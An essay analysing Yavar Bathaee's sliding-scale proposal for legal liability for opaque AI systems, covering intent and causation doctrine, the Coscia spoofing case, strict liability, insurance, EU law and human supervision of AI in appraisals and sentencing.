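# Yavar Bathaee's sliding scale for AI liability

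## The problem Bathaee set out to solve, and the proposal in outline

Yavar Bathaee's sliding scale is a proposal for deciding when people should be liable for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. A claimant would have to prove less as human supervision of the system falls, and less still if nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions. Bathaee, who has a degree in computer science and engineering, was an associate at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell when he published the idea. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Bathaee (2018) argued that intent and causation, two of the most common requirements in American law, fail when the decision-maker is a machine whose reasoning people cannot examine.

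The requirements of intent and causation were developed for human conduct. A lawyer can question a person under oath, read their e-mails and draw on common experience of why people act as they do. None of this works on software, so courts have looked instead at the people who built or ran it.

### What a court looks for: the Coscia case

A criminal case about commodities trading shows how courts do that with an ordinary computer program. In 2010 Congress made it a crime to "spoof" a market, which means placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. The following year a trader named Michael Coscia began using two programs he had commissioned. Each cycle began with a small order, for example to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. The software then placed much larger orders to buy, at rising prices, so demand seemed to surge.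 The price rose, the small order went through, and the software withdrew the large ones. It then did the same in reverse to buy the contracts back for less. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks, and a jury later convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud.

Cancelling orders is legal, and Coscia said high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. His conduct was criminal because of what he intended when he placed each large order. The prosecution had an unusually good witness to that intent in Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs would cancel the large orders after milliseconds, as soon as anyone began to trade against them, or once the small order had gone through.

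Bathaee emphasized the testimony of Park, the programmer. He wrote that the conviction was based on it, and that in most cases no such witness will exist. In a footnote he added that Coscia's order-to-fill ratio was 1,600%, against 91% for other traders. The ratio divides the average size of the orders a trader shows to the market by the average size of the orders that end in a trade, so Coscia's displayed orders were on average about sixteen times as large as his trades.

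The appeal court's opinion supports a milder version of both points. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) reported the other traders' ratios as ranging from 91% to 264%. Bathaee's footnote gives only the low end, though even the high end is far from Coscia's ratio. More important for the argument, Ripple listed six items of evidence, and only two came from Park. The rest were patterns in the trading data. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders led to a trade, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. Ripple added that no single item necessarily established spoofing.

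A prosecutor facing a program that had taught itself to spoof would still have trading records, whether or not a programmer could testify. But the records helped to convict Coscia because they supported an inference about his purpose. Had he told his software only to make money, the same figures would have shown how the software behaved without establishing his purpose. The figures might also have been less striking. Bathaee imagines an algorithm that trades honestly nine times in ten, whose owner could point to hundreds of thousands of legitimate transactions.

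### When a program works out its own strategy

Coscia's programs followed written rules, but the AI that concerns Bathaee learns from data. He illustrates the difference with two university admissions programs. The first uses a rule that anyone can read: it multiplies each applicant's test score and grades by fixed weights, adjusts for the difficulty of the school, and admits the top tenth. The second receives the same figures along with past admissions decisions and learns from them how to choose, without anyone writing a rule for it.

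Bathaee identifies two features that can make it hard to understand what such a program has learned. The first, complexity, arises in deep neural networks, which spread each decision across thousands of simple connected units, none of which holds a distinct part of the reasoning. The second, dimensionality, affects even simpler techniques such as the support vector machine, which sorts cases by finding the boundary that best separates them. With two variables, such as height and weight, the boundary is a line on a graph. With three it is a plane, and with several hundred nobody can picture it.

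Suppose a self-taught trading program starts rapidly placing and withdrawing orders. Its code contains no instruction to spoof, but it may have learned from past data that prices tend to rise when orders are placed and withdrawn. Its designer can truthfully testify that they knew nothing about the strategy, and there is no witness like Jeremiah Park to call. Failing to forbid the practice in advance may have been careless, but most criminal and fraud statutes require intent.

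Bathaee describes two idealised types of opaque system, which differ in how much an investigator can recover. With a *strong black box*, nobody can determine how the system reached a decision, which information settled the outcome or how it ranked the factors, even by testing its outputs afterwards. With a *weak black box*, an expert can probe the system and extract a loose ranking of the factors it used, which allows some rough prediction. This ranking is limited as evidence because it describes the system in general, and a factor that ranked fourth overall may have decided the case in dispute. The expert also needs a copy of the system as it was when it made the decision, which its owner may not have kept. Bathaee accepts that real systems may show only some of these traits.

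### The tests that break down

Bathaee sorts the law's many intent requirements into three groups, with names of his own.

*Effect intent* covers tests of whether a person meant to bring about the unlawful result. Bathaee's main example is market manipulation. In a commodities case, one federal court required a "conscious object of influencing prices" and held that knowing one's actions might affect the market was not enough. The people who build or use an AI system, whom Bathaee calls its "creator or user", can hardly have intended an effect that neither could predict.

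*Basis intent* covers tests of a person's reasons for an act or opinion. In a 1985 antitrust case, the owner of three ski mountains refused to sell lift tickets to the owner of a fourth, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the first owner, whose refusal had no legitimate business reason and made sense only as a way to shut out a competitor. A dominant software company might similarly use AI to remove poorly performing features from its product, and the AI might remove one that a rival depends on. It may have done so because the feature was slow, or because it had learned that hurting the rival benefits the company. If the system is a black box, a court cannot find out which.

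*Gatekeeping intent* covers tests that require proof of intent before a claim can go forward. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law with neutral aims that falls more heavily on one race is unconstitutional only if the challenger shows discriminatory intent. Bathaee particularly worries that a claimant may lose before the parties exchange evidence, and so before any expert can examine the AI.

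Causation raises a similar problem. Proximate cause limits liability to harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. Coscia's case illustrates this, although nobody disputed foresight at his trial. A witness from one trading firm said the firm lost $10,000 in an hour of dealing with him, and anyone who builds a program to distort prices can foresee that the people on the other side of the trade will lose money. The position changes without that deliberate design. Bathaee reasons that if even the creator of a black box cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either, and the rule becomes "an arbitrary cutoff for liability".

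Bathaee distinguishes proximate cause from tests that require only some link between the conduct and the injury. For instance, an investor who sues over a company's false statement must usually show reliance on it. If the investor's own AI picked the shares, it may be impossible to tell whether the statement influenced the choice. Here the AI's opacity defeats its user's claim, although in most of Bathaee's examples opacity protects the user. Anyone suing in federal court must also show an injury "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct, which is hard when a government agency has based a regulation on an opaque program.

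Intent requirements tend to appear where penalties are heaviest, in criminal, securities and antitrust law. Bathaee feared that the most harmful conduct would go unregulated merely because a machine did it.

### The sliding scale

Bathaee rejected both strict liability, under which a person answers for harm without proof of intent or carelessness, and regulations setting a minimum level of transparency. He preferred to keep the existing legal tests and vary how demanding they are on a sliding scale, depending on the AI's transparency and supervision. By supervision he means human involvement in and oversight of the AI's decisions, not the machine-learning sense of training a system on labelled data. Combining the two factors gives four categories.

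| | Transparent AI | Black-box AI |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The usual tests of intent and causation apply. | Using a system without understanding it counts as evidence of what the creator or user intended and of whether the harm was foreseeable. |
| **Less supervision** | The tests of intent and causation loosen, and the creator or user is liable under the negligent-principal rule. | Liability is broad. The creator or user bears the risks that come from the system's opacity. |

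The negligent-principal rule comes from the law of agency. Under it, an employer can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising a worker. Bathaee would hold the creator or user of an AI system to a similar duty.

Bathaee's text differs slightly from his table, which divides the bottom row by transparency. The text instead divides autonomous AI by whether anyone supervises it. The negligent-principal rule applies to AI that is "autonomous but supervised", while for unsupervised autonomous AI the only question is whether deploying it was reasonable. A transparent, unsupervised system therefore falls under the negligent-principal rule in the table but faces the harsher test in the text. Bathaee called the table a general sketch and accepted that implementing it would require revising a wide range of laws.

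### Whether existing law already copes

Bathaee's proposal assumes that ordinary doctrine fails. Several scholars of tort law, the civil law of accidents and other wrongs, think it does not fail, or fails much less badly than he claims.

One of them, Herbosch (2025), cites Bathaee's 2018 article in *Liability for AI Agents* as an example of legal writing that exaggerates how unpredictable AI is, in effect crediting existing systems with the powers of artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI with human-like range. On Herbosch's account, negligence requires only that a category of harm be foreseeable. A tool that reads medical scans will sometimes misread one, and a self-driving car will sometimes hit something, but nobody has to predict which scan or which street. A court can decide whether relying on such a system was a reasonable risk, as it would for any other risk.

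Bathaee's own footnotes lend this some support. He quotes a treatise by the torts scholar Dan Dobbs for the rule of proximate cause, which requires that the defendant could have foreseen "the kind of harm" that occurred. This rule demands much less than foreseeing how an AI system will decide, which is the foresight Bathaee finds missing. Herbosch accepts that the answer may shift as AI agents gain autonomy, and that the line between narrow and general AI will blur as they take on more kinds of task. The reply is therefore stronger for an AI system that reads scans than for a general-purpose agent, whose possible harms are much harder to list in advance.

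In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues against the claim that doctrines designed for human conduct might not function when applied to AI. The claim closely resembles Bathaee's wording, though she never names him. Her reply depends on how generally a court describes the harm. She has little difficulty with malfunctions and deliberate misuse. The hard case is an AI that pursues goals other than the ones people gave it, because nobody can say beforehand what form the failure will take. But because companies sell these products knowing that such failures happen, she would have courts decide only whether harm of that general type was foreseeable. When a victim cannot tell whose AI caused the harm, she would divide liability among manufacturers by market share, a rule borrowed from drug litigation.

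To judge whether someone took reasonable care, a court weighs the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm. Lior concedes, however, that there is no agreement yet on any of these for AI, and she says that ordinary negligence is not the appropriate measure for now. Her concession is also awkward for Bathaee, who falls back on negligence when an AI system acts with little supervision.

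Abraham and Sharkey make the case most recently in *Untangling AI Liability*, a February 2026 paper forthcoming in the California Law Review. In the abstract, they mention scholars "thwarted" by the black-box problem but do not name them. They think courts can often avoid this problem by assessing whether the defendant behaved reasonably by an objective standard, whether a product's design was defective, or whether the output defamed someone or invaded their privacy. In their view, this works because liability then depends on the outcome and not on anyone's state of mind or how the AI reached its decision.

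Much of Bathaee's evidence does not meet that condition. He drew it largely from securities, antitrust and constitutional law, where a claimant often has to prove a state of mind. None of the hypotheticals he uses to show that intent and causation tests fail involves a person injured by a machine. Accident law has long allowed claims without proof of intent, so the tort scholars' reply is a strong objection to his account of proximate cause. It is a much weaker objection to what he says about the spoofing statute, the antitrust inquiry into business reasons or the rule in *Washington v. Davis*. Coscia's spoofing conviction, for example, depended on his intent to cancel orders, and showing that the owner of a self-taught trading program had been careless would not prove that intent.

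## Why Bathaee rejects strict liability and mandatory transparency

Bathaee rejects two simpler alternatives to the sliding scale, a legal minimum of transparency for AI systems and strict liability for the harm they cause. He fears that either would hold back innovation and leave the market to large companies.

### A minimum standard of transparency

Environmental law can cap how much of a chemical a factory emits because factories can measure and reduce their emissions. Bathaee doubts that AI developers can do the same with opacity. Neural networks may become harder to audit as they grow, and AI may one day exceed human powers of analysis. A minimum transparency standard would then ban the best systems or encourage companies to get around it.

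Bathaee's doubts about mandatory transparency rest partly on the way a deep network spreads each decision across many neurons. Later research suggests that people can recover some of a network's reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models answered particular questions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

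A court would need more than these findings. The researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the parties to a lawsuit cannot switch to a decision that is easier to explain. The researchers also studied a language model, which may differ from a program that trades copper or values houses.

Even a complete causal account would not decide a legal case. *AUDITA* (2026), a technical proposal for certified records of failures in networks of AI agents, treats its findings as an input for courts, which would still apportion liability. The tracing research weakens the prediction that AI will stay opaque, but not the warning against a fixed threshold, because nobody has shown that our ability to interpret AI will keep pace with its capabilities.

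Bathaee also objects that a transparency standard would have regulators judge design. A developer might have to use a smaller, simpler network that performs worse, to satisfy officials who understand the choice less well than the developer does. But his own negligent-principal rule also has courts judge design, since liability depends on reasonable care in "monitoring, constraining, designing, testing, or deploying" an AI system. A jury is unlikely to be better at this than a specialist agency, and it decides only after the harm has occurred.

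His remaining objection is the cost of compliance. Starting a bank can take a year or more and requires permission from at least two regulators, and he fears that similar rules for AI would leave the field to companies that can afford them. A legislature can reduce that danger by exempting small firms. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) discuss in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, requires only large AI companies to report their technology's risks and their safeguards. These reports do not explain how a model reaches its decisions, but a law that required such explanations could include the same exemption.

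Bathaee does accept some regulation. He grants that regulators may need to require careful design, constrain what AI does and limit the risks that firms impose on others, and that this could take an agency with detailed rules or disclosure requirements. But an agency that enforces careful design has to judge designs, and its rules cost money to follow, so two of his three objections also apply to the regulation he would permit.

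The European Union has adopted a milder transparency duty than the one Bathaee rejects. Article 13 of its AI Act (2024) applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right, after certain decisions, to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article limits the size of a neural network or requires an explanation of its neurons. A developer can comply without sacrificing performance, but may still be unable to tell a court why the system made its decision.

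The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It is too early to know whether the duties will drive capable systems off the market.

### Strict liability and unpredictable harm

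People can respond to strict liability by taking precautions or buying insurance, but Bathaee argues that they can do neither if they cannot predict what their AI will do. The designer of an ordinary product has data on how often it injures people and how badly, but the creator of a black-box AI may have no comparable data. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) separately supports his premise, as it says the law imposes strict liability on people who create a danger because they can control it.

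Bathaee draws heavily on the law professor Yesha Yadav, whose *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) compares trading firms with a toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be defective. The manufacturer can track the toys and set money aside. A trading firm has to program its algorithms in advance, based on its best guess about how the market will behave, and other firms' algorithms may react to a mistake before anyone can stop them. In 2012, a router at the trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned for about half an hour. Trading on three exchanges was $11.8 billion higher than on the previous day, while activity on Nasdaq fell.

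Bathaee reasons that if strict liability is a poor fit for the trading programs Yadav describes, it must be a worse fit for AI. But those programs followed preset instructions. Their effects were unpredictable largely because the market was, and an owner who could read every line of code would still have been unable to predict them. Bathaee's proposal treats transparency as a way to gain foresight, stating that someone relying on fully transparent AI "will be able to foresee the effect of the AI's decisions". This does not follow when the effect depends on how thousands of other traders respond.

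Yadav also criticized negligence, on the same page that Bathaee cites against strict liability, because a trader who takes reasonable care can keep the profits from a risky strategy without paying for all the harm it causes. She suggested making exchanges contribute when a trader cannot pay, and exploring whether to slow trading down slightly. Bathaee adopts her criticism of strict liability but relies on negligence for much of his scheme.

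The law already applies strict liability to some dangers that care cannot remove. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a company blasting with dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a tiger. Both must compensate anyone injured as a result, even if they took reasonable precautions. One of Bathaee's footnotes quotes this rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The rule applies even to someone who "has exercised the utmost care".

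Steven Shavell set out economists' standard explanation for such rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose a trading program earns its owner $100 a day and, despite every reasonable precaution, costs other people an average of $150 a day. The careful owner pays nothing under negligence and keeps the program running, but under strict liability loses $50 a day and has reason to switch it off.

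The owner in this example needs only a rough idea of the average loss, not a prediction of which trades will go wrong. Bathaee's objection still has some force, because an owner who guesses too high will abandon a useful system. *Shaping our AI Future* acknowledges that strict liability could reduce activity below the best level for society, though it might also encourage safer design. In a theoretical analysis in The Economic Journal, Chen and Hua found that, for ordinary losses, setting AI liability above the actual harm can curb excessive autonomy and raise welfare even when research and development suffers. They found that regulation can work better for extreme risks, where full liability is impractical.

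*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, makes an argument for strict liability that does not depend on incentives. It argues that it is wrong to give a machine a task that calls for human care, even if this is efficient and low-risk, because it treats the people affected as unworthy of that care. If this is right, the owner's inability to predict the injury is no defence.

### Insurance and small companies

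Bathaee cites a federal appeals court's decision in *Todd v. Societe BIC* (1993) to support his claim that developers need predictability to insure themselves. In the passage he quotes, the court says that for some products that are dangerous even when properly designed, it is easier and cheaper for consumers to buy their own insurance than to seek compensation through the courts. That is a reason to doubt strict liability, but it is not evidence that developers cannot get insurance.

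Insurers need only estimate how often accidents happen and what they cost, not foresee each one. Lior mentions Munich Re and Vouch as insurers that already sell AI policies. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about cover will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Several kinds of liability policy already cover AI losses without mentioning them, and Abraham and Sharkey expect dedicated policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The insurance broker WTW was less confident, calling the future of AI cover "unclear" in *Unveiling the quasi regulatory landscape* (2025), which introduces a report produced with Lior.

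The hardest losses to insure are those that happen at the same time. Yadav notes that many trading firms use similar programs, so one error can spread widely and cost more than any single firm could pay. A firm that expects that a large loss would bankrupt it anyway may even take more risk. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what an individual company can pay.

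Bathaee's last argument against strict liability is that it may deter new companies, while those with large balance sheets may accept the risk. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites him for this point but does not test it. Lior (2021) replies most directly in *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization*, though the abstract attributes the argument only to "some". She favours strict liability and sees no substantial connection between it and the concentration of the AI industry, which is already under way. She adds that insurance could help small companies enter the market.

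There is good evidence that concentration has other causes. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, describes how companies that dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems could use that power to dominate AI. Bathaee cites a report that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM accounted for 40% of open jobs in AI. Strict liability could still increase concentration, and the protection Lior expects from insurance depends on the price of that insurance. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* warns that making commercial distributors of AI strictly liable would substantially raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance.

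### Narrower forms of strict liability

Bathaee objects to strict liability as a blanket rule but would still allow it for the most dangerous uses. Many supporters of strict liability also want to limit it. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, would reserve it for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. For credit scoring, which inevitably disadvantages some applicants, he would only have courts presume a defect and causation unless the company proves otherwise. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a compensation scheme like the one for workplace injuries, but would largely keep existing law for financial and legal AI. These limits would exclude most of the securities and commodities cases that worry Bathaee.

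The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) has similar limits. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable without being careless, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so an investor who lost money to a spoofing program could not claim under it.

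It also addresses two of Bathaee's concerns. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. And if technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that it is likely can benefit from a presumption, which the manufacturer may rebut. Hacker called the 2022 draft only "supposedly strict" because so much depended on presumptions and the disclosure of evidence, both of which remain in the final version.

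### What opacity costs under the sliding scale

These presumptions expose a manufacturer to more liability when its product is opaque, and Bathaee's scale does the same to the creator or user of an AI system. Under the black-box column of his table, liability is easier to establish against a company that cannot explain its system.

Increasing liability for opaque AI has one clear advantage over banning it. A hospital could keep using an opaque system that detects cancer better than any transparent one, provided the benefit was worth the added legal risk. Developers would also have a financial reason to improve interpretability, without a regulator having to decide how much is technically possible. On this point, the scale avoids Bathaee's objection to a minimum transparency standard.

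The sliding scale is still open to some of Bathaee's own objections to strict liability. When black-box AI operates unsupervised, its creator or user may have to pay for effects that nobody could foresee, and those are no easier to insure than they would be under strict liability. Small companies would also have to pay to argue about what was reasonable. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, makes a related point about lawsuits over false statements by AI, noting that companies must defend each claim at great expense even if they win, and that upstarts, unlike the richest companies, may not be able to insure themselves. A start-up can read a transparency standard before it builds anything, but under the sliding scale it might not learn whether its system was transparent enough until a court had decided the case.

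## When a person supervises the AI: home appraisals and criminal sentencing

Bathaee expects the least difficulty when AI only advises and a person makes the decision. His two main examples are a bank that relies on AI to value homes and a judge who consults it before sentencing. Both appear earlier in his article as cases where existing law fails.

### Why the investor would lose today

In Bathaee's example, a bank lends money against houses, packages the loans and sells investors securities backed by them. An AI system appraises the houses, and the bank includes the appraisals in the documents offering the securities for sale. The appraisals turn out to be wrong, and an investor sues under Sections 11 and 12 of the Securities Act of 1933, which provide remedies for false statements in such documents. Bathaee points out that the example is close to history, since lenders widely used simpler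 statistical programs to check home values during the mortgage bubble of 2005 to 2008.

Courts treat an appraisal as an opinion, and investors cannot recover merely because an opinion was wrong. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court reasoned that a statement of opinion affirms one fact, that the speaker actually holds it. The bank can say that it built a sophisticated system, checked it against past data and believed the results. Even if the investor showed that the testing was poor or that nobody reviewed the figures, that would not prove the bank disbelieved them.

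*Omnicare* also recognised claims that an opinion misled investors because the speaker left out important facts about how they formed it. The Court imagined a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Bathaee thinks this kind of claim would also fail if the bank relied on black-box AI. If the investor alleges that the AI ignored the size of the houses, the bank can answer that the AI had that information, and perhaps that it generally gave more weight to the number of bathrooms. Nobody could prove that it gave size too little weight. He concludes that the bank would be "functionally immune" from claims about omissions.

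This overstates the bank's protection. The Court's example depends on what the company did before it spoke, and a bank that uses AI also chooses a system, tests it and reviews the output before it speaks. E-mails and test records can show how well it did these things, even if the AI is opaque. Bathaee concedes in a footnote that the immunity assumes proper design and testing. The disclaimer he drafts for the bank also describes the AI as "tested to industry standards". That is a claim of fact, so if the bank had run no such tests, the investor could sue over it without having to overcome the rule on opinions.

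The investor's bigger problem is having to allege these failings before seeing the bank's records. Courts may be more forgiving of investors on this point than Bathaee suggests. The legal publisher Chambers warns companies that a judge may let a claim proceed because of undisclosed contrary facts, even if those facts do not wholly undermine the opinion. Opinions still have their basic protection, however. Judge Smith wrote in *Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* that accountants sued under Section 11 have protection for their opinions that does not extend to factual statements.

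Investors are already suing companies over AI, mostly over what the companies say about it. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, counted seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Shah, Riper and Nasta (2026), in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, list failures of the algorithms themselves as one of three themes in such suits.

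### Blind reliance as evidence

Under the sliding scale, the bank would be liable if it "acted unreasonably in relying on the output" of the AI. Bathaee suggests that the bank might have ignored an unreasonable result or an apparent bias in the data, or failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. He adds that continuing to rely on the AI in such circumstances may be evidence of wilful blindness or recklessness.

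This combines two different rules. The first is negligence, which would replace the rule on opinions, since a careless bank may sincerely believe its figures. The second keeps the existing tests and gives claimants a new way to prove a state of mind. But recklessness mainly helps claimants who must prove *scienter*, which the Supreme Court defines as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". *Can AI Act With Scienter?* explains that private fraud claims under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act require it. Bathaee's investor is suing under Sections 11 and 12 of a different statute, which do not. Proof of recklessness would help with an added fraud claim, but would not show that the bank disbelieved its own appraisals.

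Wilful blindness is a closer fit, because a bank that strongly suspects its figures are wrong does not believe them. In *Global-Tech* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Using an opaque system does not by itself meet either requirement. A bank can fail to understand its AI without suspecting that the values are wrong, and it is not avoiding knowledge if nobody could explain the system.

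Suppose instead that employees notice homes selling for far less than the AI's valuations, and a manager cancels the independent appraisals that would confirm the problem. That manager probably meets both requirements. Bathaee's example is less clear. In it, a trader suspects that an AI system is spoofing because it keeps placing and cancelling orders, but does not monitor or limit it. The trader has the necessary suspicion, but doing nothing is not obviously a deliberate action.

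In both examples, the most damaging evidence is that somebody ignored a warning, and that evidence would be just as damaging if the program were transparent. Opacity matters less, but it does make a bank's failure to test its AI's results look worse, because a bank that cannot check the AI's reasoning has more reason to check the results. Courts could draw that inference without changing any legal test.

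### Making the bank justify its decision

Bathaee goes further with basis intent, his term for tests of a person's reasons. Using black-box AI would be initial evidence that the user lacked sufficient justification for a decision, and the user would then have to prove that it was justified. He hopes this would encourage companies to have people check what their AI does.

Bathaee's own footnote 158 gives a reason for doubt. It concerns an investment fund that cannot prove it relied on a company's lie, because the fund's AI picked the shares. A court could instead require the company to prove that the fund did not rely on the lie. Bathaee objects that this would "only shift the problem", because the company would face "the same intractable evidentiary burden".

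His objection is stronger for the fund than for the bank. The company that lied did not choose the fund's AI and has no copy of it. The bank chose its own appraisal system, can keep a copy of every version and can stop using it if the results are hard to defend. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on dividing liability for AI, describes a similar imbalance. It argues that when harm was plainly foreseeable, a claim may fail because the victim lacks the expertise or access to prove what caused it, not because the idea of causation has broken down. Shifting the burden to the party with access helps in those cases. Access does not help with a strong black box, which reveals nothing about what drove a decision, so whoever has the burden of explaining the decision will lose.

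The bank may still be able to justify a valuation without explaining how the AI reached it. It could compare the AI's figures with later sale prices or pay human appraisers to check a sample. How much this would help is unclear, because Bathaee says ambiguously that using black-box AI is evidence of a lack of justification "apart from the past accuracy of the AI". If a good record counts as justification, the bank can rely on much the same test results it would use today. If it does not, the bank can offer little except a human check on each valuation, and the rule comes close to the strict liability he rejects. The software company whose AI removed a feature its rival needed would find justification harder still, because that dispute is about the company's reasons and there is no sale price to compare.

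It is also unclear whether the burden would shift to this bank. Bathaee first applies the rule to black-box AI in general, but two sentences later he refers only to "autonomous AI". He discusses the appraisals under the heading of supervised AI, so if the rule covers only autonomous AI, the bank would not have to justify its figures.

### The sentencing judge

In Bathaee's sentencing example, a judge uses an AI system trained on years of past sentences. The system recommends a sentence based partly on how likely the defendant is to reoffend. If past sentences reflect racial bias and zip codes correlate with race, the system may learn to treat a defendant's zip code as decisive. A challenger could show that, over time, the sentences are harsher for defendants of one race. But *Washington v. Davis* also requires proof of discriminatory intent, which neither the AI nor a judge who simply follows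 it most of the time has.

Examining the system might not help. An expert might find that zip code ranks third or fourth among the factors, but the government could reply that the ranking reflects a heavier burden on poorer people, which *Davis* allows. Bathaee notes that claims that survive *Davis* often involve very clear evidence, such as officials describing a policy in racial terms.

The defendant may not learn how the system works. Bathaee cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a prediction of reoffending even though neither the judge nor the defendant had seen the data and method behind it. The court relied on a written warning to judges about the method's dangers. Critics replied that the warning gave judges little help in deciding how far to discount the prediction.

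This analysis comes from Part III of Bathaee's article, which argues that intent tests fail. In Part VI he uses the same judge as an example of supervised AI, which he says is "unlikely to pose significant problems" for those tests because the judge "ultimately makes decisions himself". For AI that operates autonomously, and only for that, he proposes a looser version of *Davis*. A challenger could obtain evidence, and perhaps constitutional review, by showing that the government was negligent in training, testing or deploying the AI. A defendant sentenced by a judge who follows the AI would still have to prove an intent that, on Bathaee's own account, the judge does not have.

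His rule about blind reliance does not solve this problem, because a judge may be careless or even reckless about bias in an AI system without wanting to treat any race worse. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, citing Bathaee, also notes that American courts have not typically treated training on biased data as evidence of intent to harm.

The simplest fix would be to apply the looser version of *Davis* whenever opaque AI substantially influences a government decision, whether or not an official approves the result. Courts would then examine how the government tested and deployed the system instead of looking for the judge's motive. The challenger would gain access to evidence but would not automatically win. However, Bathaee would have to give up his claim that ordinary intent tests work well enough when a person makes the final decision.

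### Whether people can supervise AI

That claim also assumes that the person can notice when the AI is wrong. Several legal writers give reasons to doubt this, although they write about human oversight in general and are not replying to Bathaee.

One of them is Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the online digest of the journal that published Bathaee's article. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had already malfunctioned, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route. People also pay less attention when they monitor a system that usually works. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned.

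A judge considering a sentence has more time to think than a pilot does, so lapses in attention are less of a concern than too much trust in the AI. Htin also points out that if a hospital buys AI because it detects patterns doctors cannot see, the doctors may be unable to verify what it finds, and this point applies to judges as well.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, points out that users often cannot distinguish an AI system's errors from its successes. No theory of negligence makes people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented, so Selbst predicts that injured people will regularly lose negligence suits. The problem is less severe for home appraisals, because the bank can eventually compare the appraisal with a sale price. A judge who sends someone to prison cannot find out whether that person would have reoffended if released. Selbst thinks negligence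 law may need legislation requiring AI to be interpretable and transparent, a remedy close to the one Bathaee rejects.

Jurors may blame supervisors even for harm the supervisors could not have prevented. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested this with people eligible for jury service. One experiment involved a crash in a partly self-driving car, and another involved a racially biased bail decision made with the help of an algorithm. Participants placed most of the fault on the person who took over from the machine, even when that person probably could not have met any relevant standard of care. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. They assigned more fault to those they considered capable of moral choice. Teaching people how hard it is to take over from a machine may partly correct the bias.

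The cases were hypothetical, and judges rather than juries decide whether a sentence is constitutional. But the pattern resembles what happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in the safety driver's position a "liability sponge".

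Selbst fears that supervisors will escape liability and leave victims without compensation, while Avery fears that they will take too much of the blame. They could both be right, since Selbst is describing legal doctrine and Avery how jurors might apply it. Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, think, like Bathaee, that legal tests for intent and causation fail when AI makes judgments its creators did not anticipate. They call for human oversight so that there is somebody "who can be held accountable", but concede that oversight does not solve the problem of accountability. They want the supervisor to act as the machine's conscience, and they want the most dangerous uses of AI banned.

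### Supervision in name only

If supervision is often ineffective, Bathaee's scale may give companies a reason to add nominal supervision. Suppose a bank's AI values thousands of homes a day and publishes the results automatically. Because the system is autonomous, the looser tests apply. The bank then hires someone to approve the valuations, who spends a few seconds on each. If this counts as supervision, investors must again prove the usual state of mind, although their risk has hardly changed.

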